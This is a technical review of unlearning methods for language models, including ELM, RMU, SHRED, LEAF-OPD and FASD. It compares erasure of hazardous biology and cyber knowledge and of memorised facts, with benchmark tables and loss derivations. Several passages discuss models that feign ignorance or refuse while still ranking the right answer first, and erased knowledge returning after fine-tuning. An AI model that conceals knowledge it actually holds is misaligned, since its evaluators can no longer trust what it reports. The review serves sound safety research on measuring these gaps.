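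To limit side effects, they changed only a small part of the model, using a common technique called low-rank adaptation. Instead of adjusting a whole matrix of weights $W_0$, training learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, which ELM uses, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, so together they contain 32,768 numbers. On Zephyr-7B, the researchers added these updates only to layers 4 to 7 because they found that changing early layers erased knowledge better than changing late ones. Higher ranks brought no clear improvement. Compared with the low-rank updates, training all the weights in the chosen layers lowered the biology score from 29.7 to 25.4, but it also lowered MMLU from 56.6 to 45.2 and more than halved the conversation score.

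The update can also be stored separately from the model. Bau Lab, which developed ELM, published its update to Zephyr-7B as *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, a file of about 5 MB that users load on top of the original model. Anyone with both parts can leave out the update as easily as a prompt. A developer who wants to publish weights that include the change would have to merge the two first.

### Scores on hazardous knowledge

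Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on six models. Each cell shows the score before and after training, and guessing earns 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
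| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

Training removed between 82% and 91% of the points the models scored above guessing on biology, and between 4% and 13% on MMLU. The two largest models started with much more hazardous knowledge but ended only a few points above the small ones. They also lost a smaller share of their general knowledge than the small models. Scores also fell slightly on harmless subjects close to the erased ones, which Gandikota and colleagues list as a limitation.

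How ELM compares with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations, depends on the model. For Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues downloaded the best version published by RMU's developers. It scored within a point of ELM on every test, with 30.5 on biology, 27.3 on cybersecurity and 57.5 on MMLU. They had to tune RMU themselves for the other models, and it did much worse there. On Mistral-7B, its MMLU score fell to 27.1, little better than guessing. ELM's large advantages may partly reflect that tuning.

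ELM's clearest advantage on Zephyr-7B was readability. The researchers gave each model WMDP questions without the answer options and let it write up to 500 tokens. They then used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compute the perplexity of the text, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. The original Zephyr-7B had a perplexity of 6.0, the ELM model 10.9 and the RMU model 24.8. RMU's sample answers consist largely of stray words and symbols.

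Low perplexity doesn't guarantee sensible text, though, because repetition is easy to predict. A version of ELM with two of its training signals replaced by random ones had a perplexity of 9.54, slightly lower than the full method's. That version's sample answer counts upwards and repeats the word fragment "crefactor" after each number.

ELM left more knowledge of Harry Potter in place. Gandikota and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 passages from the novels and tested it with four-option multiple-choice questions. The score fell from 66.4 to 38.3, which removes 68% of the points above guessing, while MMLU fell from 47.0 to 45.3. Eldan and Russinovich's model still scored 58.6, and RMU scored 51.0. RMU used a different copy of the books because it did much worse on the one used for ELM, and Gandikota and colleagues say a more thorough search for settings might improve its result.

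### Which parts cause the forgetting

They also retrained Zephyr-7B with parts of the method removed or replaced. Lower is better for WMDP and perplexity, and higher is better for MMLU.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
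| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random text for fluency | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |

The cyber score for full ELM comes from the main results, since the paper's ablation table prints 77.2, which appears to be a misprint.

The random erase target replaces the target logits with random numbers and keeps everything else the same. This tests whether any disturbance of the model's predictions on biology text is enough to make it forget biology. The model trained this way still scored 57.9 on biology, losing only about a sixth of its points above guessing, so the expert-novice target must carry information about the subject, even at a strength where it could be very noisy. In cybersecurity, however, random targets lowered the score to 28.7, nearly as far as the expert-novice targets did, so the prompts seem to have contributed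 little there.

Without the retain loss, the model lost all its abilities, including its performance on MMLU and its ability to hold a conversation. The prompts name bioweapons, but this doesn't confine the damage to that subject, because the student never sees the prompts. It has to learn from the retain text where its behavior should stay the same.

The version without an erase loss still had the fluency training with its stock reply. It wrote very predictable text and kept all of its multiple-choice knowledge of biology, scoring 64.8. Training a model to change the subject in conversation evidently does nothing to stop it from picking the right option from a list.

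Fluency training seems to reduce forgetting. On Llama-3-8B, the biology score was about 28 without the fluency loss and 37 with it at the standard weight. Without the fluency loss, the two largest models still wrote readable text, and Llama-3-70B scored 32.1 on biology and 75.7 on MMLU, slightly better on both than with it. These runs are the cleanest evidence for the expert-novice target, since they contain no stock reply.

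These results show that the content of the target matters, at least for biology. But none of the versions trains a student on the plain novice with the same retain and fluency losses. Forgetting is weaker at low $\eta$, which suggests that exaggeration helps, but the target there still depends on a comparison between the novice and an expert, so it doesn't show how training on the plain novice would perform.

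### The novice writer and the rubbish coder

The sample answers from the ELM version of Zephyr-7B are strange. One question is about the role of an EBV protein in the development of cancer, and it uses only the abbreviation "EBV". The reply goes from a proposal for something "more fun and carefree" to computer viruses, then to whether "the novice writer" really doesn't know about the connection to EBV, and ends with a video game.

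The question didn't mention a novice. The phrase probably comes from the training target. A prompt containing the word "novice" makes that word more likely in the text that follows, and an expert prompt doesn't, so the formula raises the word's probability along with everything else that separates the two. The student may also have learned the phrase from the fluency examples, which the same formula helped generate. Either way, the student repeats part of the prompt's wording even though it no longer has the prompt.

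The reply also correctly treats EBV as a virus, though the question doesn't say that it is one. In another sample, someone asks how to list the options in a module of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The model describes itself as "a total rubbish coder" who is only starting to learn Ruby, which is the language Metasploit is written in, though the question doesn't mention it. In both cases the model plays someone who knows little but reveals a fact that a person with no knowledge of the subject wouldn't know. These facts are harmless, and a developer might well want to keep them, but they suggest that the behaviour in these samples is closer to acting than to never having read about the subject.

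Other answers don't read like a novice's. When asked about the significance of a certain kind of viral clone, the model produced a page of motivational quotations with doubtful attributions. On unrelated questions, it mostly wrote what the original model would have. Its chocolate cake recipe is nearly identical to the original model's, with chocolate chips added. Its answer about the moons of Mars gives two different distances for Phobos, but a single slip could be chance.

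### Exaggeration without training

The formula needs only the original model and two prompts, so an operator could use it to choose every token of an answer without any training. Gandikota and colleagues used it this way to generate text for the fluency loss. They took the idea from classifier-free guidance, a way of steering image generators that other researchers had already adapted to language models. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, a 2023 paper that Gandikota also worked on, had trained an image generator in a similar way, with a teacher that steers away from the unwanted concept. Its method removed sexual content about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers an unmodified image generator as it generates an image.

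Steering at inference roughly triples the computation, because for every token the model has to run once with no prompt, once with the novice prompt and once with the expert prompt. The operator also has to decide when to turn steering on, because it would distort answers about other subjects wherever the two prompts lead to different predictions. Training removes the need for that decision because the retain loss protects those answers, and the trained model runs only once per token.

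ELM thus combines two separate changes. One is the exaggeration, which makes the target more ignorant than a prompted novice. The other is the training, which stores the result in the weights. A fair test of either would need WMDP scores for four versions of the same model:

| | Plain novice | Exaggerated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts at inference, weights unchanged | no score | no score |
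| Trained into the weights | no score | 29.7 |

Gandikota and colleagues report a score for only one of the four, the ELM model. They compare it with the unmodified model, RMU, a method called RepNoise and, for Harry Potter, the model that Eldan and Russinovich trained. They don't test the original model with the novice prompt in place, although that baseline would require no training.

Other studies allow only a rough comparison. Kim and colleagues also used Zephyr-7B, and their instruction to know nothing left the biology score at 52.6. Thaker and colleagues' unmodified model scores within a point of Gandikota and colleagues' original Zephyr-7B on biology, cybersecurity and MMLU, and the two studies' RMU scores are just as close. The testing conditions were therefore probably similar enough to compare biology scores of 48.7 for Thaker and colleagues' prefix and 29.7 for ELM. That 19-point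 difference is too large to be explained by differences in scoring. ELM also did better on MMLU, scoring 56.6 against the prefix's 46.1.

That makes ELM better than two particular prompts, but neither contrasted a novice with an expert, and the one from Thaker and colleagues asked for wrong answers. If ELM's own novice prompt left the biology score near 50, copying it faithfully would have failed, and the exaggeration would account for most of the drop in ELM's score. If the prompt alone lowered the score to around 30, the expert and the large $\eta$ would be unnecessary, at least for this test.

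The exaggerated version could score close to zero if it were tested at inference. Suppose that on a question with four options the original model gives the right one a probability of 0.70 and each wrong one 0.10. The expert prompt changes these to 0.85 and 0.05, and the novice prompt changes them to 0.55 and 0.15. At $\eta = 5$ the formula gives the right option a probability of about 0.001. A model could only avoid right answers this consistently by using its knowledge.

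The trained ELM models score slightly above 25% instead, so they don't seem to have learned to avoid the right option. This is probably because their training used passages of text and not lists of options to reject, so on the test they lost the ability to tell the options apart. If so, the student imitates ignorance better than its teacher would on the same questions, because it copied the teacher imperfectly. Testing the teacher would show whether this is true.

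Gandikota and colleagues also report that ELM resisted automated searches for adversarial prompts, and that simple classifiers found little trace of the erased knowledge in the model's internal activity. They also found that further training restored part of that knowledge.

### Targets without a persona

ELM uses both prompts to produce a version of the model's predictions that reflects less knowledge. Two methods from 2026 do this without a prompt, by interfering with the model's calculations or editing its output probabilities.

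Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, make the teacher less attentive. When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information to take from it. Their teacher divides the scores behind those weights by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V; \tau) = \text{Softmax}\left( \frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau \sqrt{d_k}} \right) V$$

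$Q$ and $K$ produce the scores, $d_k$ is a fixed scaling number, and $V$ holds the information that the weights combine. Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their weights are normally 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With $\tau = 2$ they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the teacher relies less on the most relevant token. At a very high temperature, all earlier tokens count almost equally and the teacher writes nonsense. The researchers look for a value in between, where the teacher forgets facts but can still form sentences.

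They checked whether such a value exists on TOFU, the test with fictitious authors. GPT-4o marked each word of the correct answers as factual or grammatical. As the temperature rose, the teacher's probabilities for the factual words fell much faster than those for words such as "is" and "the". The student learns to match this teacher on the forget set through the same KL divergence used with a prompted teacher, plus a separate loss to preserve other knowledge.

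With 20 authors to forget, the results as percentages were as follows. Both columns combine several measures, and higher is better.

| Method | Usefulness | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Smoothed attention | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Best method that trains "I don't know" replies | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.0 |

The student kept nearly all of its usefulness and forgot more than the alternatives did. Zare Zade and colleagues also tested the method on MUSE and WMDP and report that it did better than earlier methods in most cases. An operator could run the smoothed model directly, but the smoothing would weaken its knowledge of every subject. Training limits the effect to the material to be forgotten, as it does with the image noise in VGID.

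Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, edit the target probabilities directly. Their starting point is similar to UNDIAL, an older method that lowers the logit of the memorised token at every position in the forget set and trains the model towards the result. This also penalises ordinary words that any fluent writer would use there. SHRED is more selective:

1. The original model reads a text to forget and gives a probability to each actual next token.
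2. The method ranks the positions by that probability and marks a chosen share with the lowest values. These tend to be names, dates and other specific facts. It skips the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because there is little text before them.
3. At the marked positions, it removes the memorised token from the target and rescales the rest. At the other positions it leaves the original probabilities alone.
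4. The student learns to match these targets, again by minimising a KL divergence.

In the scurvy example, the original model gives C, D and K probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Removing C and rescaling leaves D with 0.75 and K with 0.25, so the original model's second most likely answer becomes the most likely. ELM's target at $\eta = 5$ favours K, because the replacement for the right answer depends on the novice. A stricter version of SHRED also removes the smallest group of top tokens that together reach 90%, to stop the model from rephrasing the fact. In this example, that would remove C and D and leave only K.

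SHRED uses the unmarked positions in place of a retain set. On Hubble-YAGO, a collection of facts about people and places, it lowered word-for-word recall from 1.000 to 0.113 without harming general knowledge. A model trained without the facts scored 0.119. SHRED was less successful on the news articles in MUSE. Recall fell from 0.584 to 0.202, again close to that of a model trained without the data, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 0.552 to 0.389.

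Hu and colleagues claim that SHRED has the best tradeoff between forgetting and usefulness on all four of their tests, but their own table contains an exception. On RWKU, the test with famous people, a competing method that, unlike SHRED, uses a retain set left slightly less of the targeted knowledge in the model (26.5 against 27.7) and preserved more general ability (58.2 against 56.5). The same method left the model unusable on the Harry Potter test.

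Self-distillation can therefore produce forgetting without a persona, at least when the aim is to remove particular authors, people or texts. It is harder to say whether a persona helps erase a whole subject, because neither paper's main comparisons include ELM or a prompted novice. SHRED needs the actual sentences to identify which tokens to remove, whereas a pair of prompts describes the whole subject and could in principle make a dangerous continuation less likely even if it appears in none of the training passages. The failure of random targets on biology gives this idea some support, but comparing ELM with smoothed attention on the same WMDP models would test it more directly.

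## Does the prompted teacher keep correcting after the first words?

DUET trains a student only on the first word of its answer, because an answer that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to reveal the fact. *LEAF-OPD* instead uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a whole answer and a teacher instructed to withhold the subject scores every token. Early in training the student still knows the subject, so most of what it writes is the true answer. The teacher can correct it only by making those words less likely, one after another, and in the experiments this correction often faded after the first token.

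In one example from TOFU, the test with fictitious authors, the original model is asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and answers that he was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. The teacher's prompt describes the question as a request for a private person's details and tells the teacher to decline politely. When the teacher writes its own answer, it apologises and refuses. The researchers also had the teacher score the original model's answer token by token. The prompt made the first token much less likely but had little effect on later tokens.

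A likely reason is that a language model predicts each word from everything before it. Once the text reads "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", the answer is already under way, and a sentence that starts like this nearly always names a place. The instruction to refuse is still in the prompt, but by then most of the evidence points to a place name. (The surname would also help a model that had never read about this author to guess Kuwait.)

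### Measuring the correction

To measure the fading, the researchers have the original model write an answer $y$ to a forget question $x$. For each token $y_t$, they compare the log-probability that the teacher $\pi_T$ gives it with the prompt $c$ and without it:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. A negative $\Delta_t$ means that the prompt makes the token less likely. The Supervision Signal is the average of $-\Delta_t$ from position $s$ to position $e$:

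$$SS(s, e) = -\frac{1}{e - s + 1} \sum_{t=s}^{e} \Delta_t$$

$SS_1$ covers the whole answer and $SS_{0.5}$ only its second half. The following probabilities, for an author called Mara Lind, are invented.

| Token | Without the prompt | With the prompt | $\Delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.90 | 0.0009 | −6.91 |
| Lind | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| born | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
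| in | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Oslo | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.11 |

$SS_1$ is 1.24, almost all of it from the first token, while $SS_{0.5}$ is 0.07. If this teacher generated its own answer, it would almost never begin with the author's name. But after the words "Mara Lind was born in", it would still output "Oslo" 81% of the time.

*LEAF-OPD* counts a teacher as good if both measures, averaged over the forget questions used in training, exceed 1. With natural logarithms, an average of 1 means the prompt typically divides a token's probability by about 2.7. The invented teacher would meet this threshold on the whole answer but not on the second half. The researchers report no tests of other thresholds, so 1 is best read as a rule of thumb.

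The measure also gives every token the same weight. A teacher could score well by making "was" and "born" unlikely while leaving the probability of "Oslo" unchanged, even though only "Oslo" reveals the fact. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) makes the related point that, in self-distillation generally, a bigger disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make the update more useful.

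Similar fading occurs outside unlearning. In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the solutions to mathematics problems and checked how often its top prediction was the next token of the solution. The larger of their two teachers was right 80.4% of the time when the preceding text came from the solution, but only 6.5% of the time when it came from the untrained student's own attempt. Replacing more and more of the correct text with random tokens also lowered accuracy steadily, to 3.8%. Part of the drop on the student's attempts is automatic, because the solution's next token may no longer fit once the student has diverged from the solution. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) also finds a loss of training signal in on-policy distillation. Its remedy changes the student's input during the update but still gives the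 teacher the full text.

### Strengthening the teacher, then copying it

LEAF-OPD has two stages. The first produces a teacher that passes the check, and the second trains a student to copy it:

1. The researchers compute both measures for the original model with its prompt. If both exceed 1, this model becomes the teacher.
2. If not, they fine-tune it lightly to refuse when it has the prompt. For TOFU they used 20 examples about other made-up people, which GPT-5.6-Luna wrote. For RWKU, the test with famous people, they used 240 synthetic records, and for the news articles in MUSE 100 of the 2,666 source records.
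3. They make two copies of the resulting model. One is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is the student.
4. The student answers each question without a prompt, and training brings its probabilities at every token closer to the teacher's.

The fine-tuning for the news articles addresses the fading most directly. In half of the examples to forget, the refusal follows up to 20 tokens of the true article, so the teacher learns to stop partway through a text.

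The loss for questions to forget is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f,\; y \sim \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the student's answer. The loss for questions to retain is the same with the prompt $c$ left out. The student therefore learns from a refusing teacher on one set of questions and an ordinary one on the other. DUET's teacher has its instruction for both sets.

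One problem with a fading correction is that the factor $1/T$ dilutes it. If the teacher disagrees with the student only at the first token of a 30-token answer, the average is one thirtieth of the disagreement at that token.

The teacher's prompts during training are stricter than most ignorance prompts. The TOFU prompt says that the question belongs to the forget set and gives the exact refusal to use. The RWKU prompt says that knowledge about the person is gone and allows only the reply "I don't know." On Qwen3-8B, training took 20 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for the other trained methods the researchers timed.

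### Forward and reverse KL

The loss above uses the *forward* KL divergence, which puts the teacher first, while the *reverse* KL divergence puts the student first. Both have the same minimum, but their gradients push the student towards it with different strength.

Training changes the student's logits, so what matters is how steeply each divergence changes with the logit $z_k$ of a token $k$. With $P_t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $P_s$ for the student's, *LEAF-OPD* derives

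$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_s)}{\partial z_k} = P_s(k) - P_t(k)$$

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(P_s \,\|\, P_t)}{\partial z_k} = P_s(k) \left[ \log \frac{P_s(k)}{P_t(k)} - D_{KL}(P_s \,\|\, P_t) \right]$$

Suppose only "I'm" and "Mara" can begin an answer. The teacher gives "I'm" a probability of 0.99, and the untrained student gives it 0.001. The forward slope for "I'm" is 0.001 − 0.99, or −0.989, which pushes its probability up strongly. The reverse slope is about −0.011, about 86 times weaker, because its formula multiplies by the student's tiny probability for "I'm".

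A student that almost never says "I'm sorry" therefore learns the phrase slowly from the reverse divergence. This matters less with a strong teacher, which also corrects later tokens, than with a weak one, which teaches the student almost nothing after the first few tokens.

The researchers tested this on TOFU with two authors to forget. In each cell below, the first number is for Llama-2-7B and the second for Qwen3-8B. Overlap is ROUGE-L between the model's answers and the true ones, so lower means less leakage. Usefulness combines scores on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

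| Training | Overlap on forget questions | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher, reverse KL | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.689 / 0.642 |
| Strong teacher, forward KL | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.691 / 0.634 |
| Weak teacher, reverse KL | 0.736 / 0.554 | 0.633 / 0.552 |
| Weak teacher, forward KL | 0.039 / 0.003 | 0.630 / 0.542 |
| First token only, reverse KL | 0.917 / 0.270 | 0.626 / 0.642 |
| First token only, forward KL | 0.449 / 0.288 | 0.622 / 0.642 |

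The direction hardly matters with a strong teacher, but with a weak one, switching from reverse to forward removed most of the remaining leakage on Llama-2-7B and nearly all of it on Qwen3-8B. Because the main experiments used the reverse direction, they made strengthening the teacher look more necessary for plain refusal than it is. The weak teacher did lower Qwen3-8B's usefulness by about 0.1, and switching to the forward direction did not restore it.

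Training on the first token alone worked badly here, unlike in DUET. Several differences between the methods could explain this. DUET matches raw logits and is very sensitive to the learning rate. It also targeted knowledge from general training, whereas TOFU models recite memorised answers and could slip back into them more easily after an imperfect start.

Leaving out the retain questions hurt Qwen3-8B most, reducing its usefulness to 0.017. Llama-2-7B's usefulness was higher, at 0.658, but its overlap on the forget questions was 0.514.

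### The missing test of the teacher

*LEAF-OPD* compares its results on TOFU with two methods that leave the weights unchanged, the flipped-label prompt from Pawelczyk and colleagues and a written instruction. Forget quality in the table is the p-value of a test that compares a model's truth ratios with those of a model never trained on the two authors. A higher value means weaker evidence that their truth ratios differ. Again, the first number is for Llama-2-7B and the second is for Qwen3-8B.

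| Method | Forget quality | Usefulness | Overlap, forget questions | Overlap, retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.000004 / 0.007 | 0.624 / 0.635 | 0.985 / 0.933 | 0.982 / 0.914 |
| Never trained on the two authors | 1 / 1 | 0.627 / 0.647 | 0.408 / 0.386 | 0.983 / 0.897 |
| Flipped-label prompt | 0.0005 / 0.054 | 0.624 / 0.635 | 0.477 / 0.462 | 0.982 / 0.914 |
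| Written instruction | 0.0005 / 0.007 | 0.624 / 0.635 | 0.592 / 0.462 | 0.982 / 0.914 |
| Training on "I don't know" replies | 0.003 / 0.029 | 0.632 / 0.597 | 0.175 / 0.648 | 0.917 / 0.667 |
| LEAF-OPD | 0.014 / 0.097 | 0.689 / 0.642 | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.938 / 0.676 |

LEAF-OPD leaks far less than either prompt, but it doesn't resemble a model that was never trained on the authors. Such a model still tries to answer, and its attempts share about 40% of their wording with the correct answers, since most answers repeat the author's name and phrases such as "was born in". A refusal shares almost none of that wording. On this measure, the flipped-label prompt is closer to real ignorance, while LEAF-OPD is better at withholding the answer.

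With more authors to forget, the difference from real ignorance is obvious. Forget quality on Llama-2-7B was about $10^{-9}$ with ten authors and $10^{-17}$ with twenty. The model still refused reliably and kept its usefulness at about 0.67, while most other methods left the model useless with that many authors to forget.

The researchers favoured the prompts by assuming a perfect sorter that adds the prompt only to questions about the forgotten authors. Both prompts therefore match the original model exactly on everything else, but a real sorter would make mistakes. The comparison also puts the prompts at a disadvantage, because the written instruction was much gentler than the one LEAF-OPD's teacher had. The written instruction asks the model to avoid providing the information, say that it can't, or claim that it has too little information, but doesn't dictate a refusal.

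A fair comparison would put the teacher's prompt before the questions at inference, with both the original and the strengthened weights. *LEAF-OPD* reports neither run. It tests the strengthened teacher by itself and finds an overlap of 0.932 on the forget questions, which the researchers take as a sign that distillation produces most of the effect. But a teacher that refuses when prompted could hardly score 0.932 with its prompt, so it must have been tested without one. The score shows that the light fine-tuning didn't teach the model to refuse unprompted.

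The gain over the prompt baseline could therefore come from a stricter prompt or from the distillation, and these results can't separate the two. On the Kuwait City question, the prompted teacher refused even before strengthening. If it does the same on most of the forget questions, it would also score close to zero for overlap, and the student's advantage would be that it needs no sorter or prompt.

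The gain in usefulness on Llama-2-7B has a similar problem. The score rose from 0.624 to 0.689, but the strengthened teacher had already reached 0.672 before distillation. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from fine-tuning on 20 examples of refusing to answer, and it isn't clear why that should make a model more useful.

### Famous people and news articles

The RWKU results use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each score is the percentage of the true answer's wording that the model reproduced, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

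| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| ReRULE | 26.5 | 13.1 | 33.2 | 74.1 |
| LEAF-OPD | 13.1 | 5.9 | 29.2 | 77.1 |

The strongest competitor is ReRULE, which trains refusals by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three kinds of probe, LEAF-OPD leaked about a third less than ReRULE and kept slightly more of the neighbouring facts. LEAF-OPD's lead is smallest on the adversarial probes, where it leaked almost five times as much as on plain questions. Every forget question in its training data had to name the famous person, which may have left it less resistant to indirect questions. The researchers did not test any prompts on RWKU.

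On the news articles in MUSE, the student had to refuse in the middle of a text as well as at the start. For 200 articles to forget and 200 to keep, the researchers added 1 to 64 tokens of the model's own continuation to the question before the student continued. Word-for-word recall fell from 58.4 to 5.2, and the score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 63.9 to 25.6. A model trained without those articles scored higher on both measures (20.8 and 33.1).

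Knowledge of the other articles also fell, from 55.2 to 32.5. The researchers call this the best result among methods that meet their criteria, but their criterion for retained knowledge required only a nonzero score. SHRED kept more of this knowledge but also left more word-for-word recall.

### Suppressing the answer separately from teaching the refusal

A strengthened teacher makes the student refuse more firmly, but a student that refuses can still know the answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, therefore train for the two aims separately. Their method, FASD, is for models that read images as well as text, and its goal is what they call *honest ignorance*, where a model's claim not to know is true. They set three conditions for it:

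- When the model must choose between options, the right one should rank neither consistently first nor consistently last, since someone could exploit either pattern.
- The model should say that it doesn't know when someone asks about forgotten material, and only then.
- Its performance on everything else should stay the same.

For the first condition, FASD lowers the probability of the answer itself. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it acts only on the tokens of "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. For each of those tokens, $\rho_t$ is the student's log-probability minus the original model's. The loss is

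$$\mathcal{L}_{span} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \sum_{t \in S} \log \sigma(-\beta \rho_t)$$

where $S$ is the set of answer tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.4. The downward push on each token has strength $2\sigma(\beta\rho_t)$. It starts at 1 and drops to about 0.12 once the token is a thousand times less likely than before, so training eases off instead of driving the name to the very bottom of the ranking.

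In the second condition, the student copies a prompted teacher on answers that the student wrote. The prompt tells the teacher that it has no information about the person and doesn't recognise them. As in LEAF-OPD, Chen, Wen and colleagues found that a teacher that sees part of the forgotten name tends to complete it. Their method, FASD, edits the teacher's probabilities instead of retraining the teacher. Suppose that after "The person's name is Jasper", the teacher gives "Norwood" 0.90, a full stop 0.06 and "and" 0.04. FASD sets "Norwood" to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. It always blocks the first token of a forgotten name, but blocks later tokens only when the student has just written the part before them, so the student can still use ordinary words that contain the same fragments.

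For the third condition, a copy of the original model with the correct answer in its prompt teaches the student on questions to retain. Training uses four questions to retain for every question to forget.

### Does the refusal conceal the answer?

To find out, Chen, Wen and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B 120 multiple-choice questions about people it should have forgotten. They asked each question twice, first normally and then with an instruction to name one of four options, and scored the options by the probabilities the model gave them. They also tested the unchanged model with a prompt telling it to reply "I don't know", and with steering, which adds a refusal signal to the model's internal activity. The last four rows come from versions of FASD that each had one part removed. A judge model scored the refusals from 0 to 5.

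| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Quality of refusals | Accuracy on retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.67 | 64.17 | | 59.79 |
| Prompt only | 0.00 | 43.33 | | |
| Steering | 0.00 | 45.83 | | |
| FASD | 5.00 | 15.83 | 4.42 | 62.33 |
| No suppression of the answer | 42.50 | 50.00 | 4.10 | 49.18 |
| No copying of refusals | 53.33 | 58.33 | 1.09 | 60.17 |
| No masking of the teacher | 16.67 | 21.67 | 4.50 | 57.04 |
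| No retain questions | 3.33 | 8.33 | 5.00 | 2.24 |

With the prompt the model refused every question, yet it still ranked the right option first 43% of the time.

The version without answer suppression is the closest to a student that only copies a prompted teacher. It refused well in open conversation, but its forced-choice accuracy was 50%, no better than prompting alone achieved, although the prompts differ and the gap is only eight questions. This result directly supports what the persona studies suggested, that a faithful copy would inherit its teacher's preference for the right answer.

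The effects of the two parts are less separate than the design implies, however. Suppressing the answer without copying refusals lowered forced-choice accuracy by only 6 points, and copying refusals without suppression lowered it by 14, but doing both lowered it by 48. Removing the preference for the right option takes both parts, so copying refusals contributes to the forgetting as well as to how the model declines to answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues don't explain the interaction.

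FASD's 15.83% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could mean that the model has learned to avoid the right option. The researchers first checked where the right option appeared. It came first in 15.83% of the questions, second in 30.00%, third in 30.00% and last in 24.17%, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.09). They then rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and accuracy rose to 27.71%. Both results fit honest ignorance on these questions, though 120 questions are too few to rule out a modest bias.

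The forgetting only partly carried over to a test set with reworded questions and altered photographs of the same people. On that set, FASD lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 60.83% to 40.00%, and the overlap between its open answers and the truth barely fell, from 0.354 to 0.329. With reworded questions but the original photographs, accuracy was only 3.89%, so the altered photographs are the more likely cause of the incomplete forgetting. On the same test set, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B's multiple-choice accuracy fell further, from 49.17% to 7.50%, but the overlap between its open answers and the truth didn't fall.

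### Separate prompts for forgetting and retaining

*CUSE* addresses the weak spots in the teacher's correction differently, by giving more weight to the tokens that reveal what the model should forget. For example, an answer about a photograph may name the person and describe their coat, and the model should forget the name but still be able to describe the coat.

The researchers find the revealing tokens by changing the evidence. The student writes an answer, and the original model scores it twice, once with the real input and once with a different face or name put in. For each token,

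$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x^{cf}, y_{<t})$$

where $x^{cf}$ is the altered input. LEAF-OPD's $\Delta_t$ measures how far an instruction makes a token less likely, while this one measures how much the token depends on who is in the picture. About a fifth of the tokens turned out to be highly sensitive. CUSE turns the positive differences into a score $a_t$ between 0 and 1, sets each token's weight to $1 + 2a_t$, and rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer. In a five-token answer where one token has a score of 1 and the others 0, the weights are 2.14 for that token and 0.71 for each of the rest.

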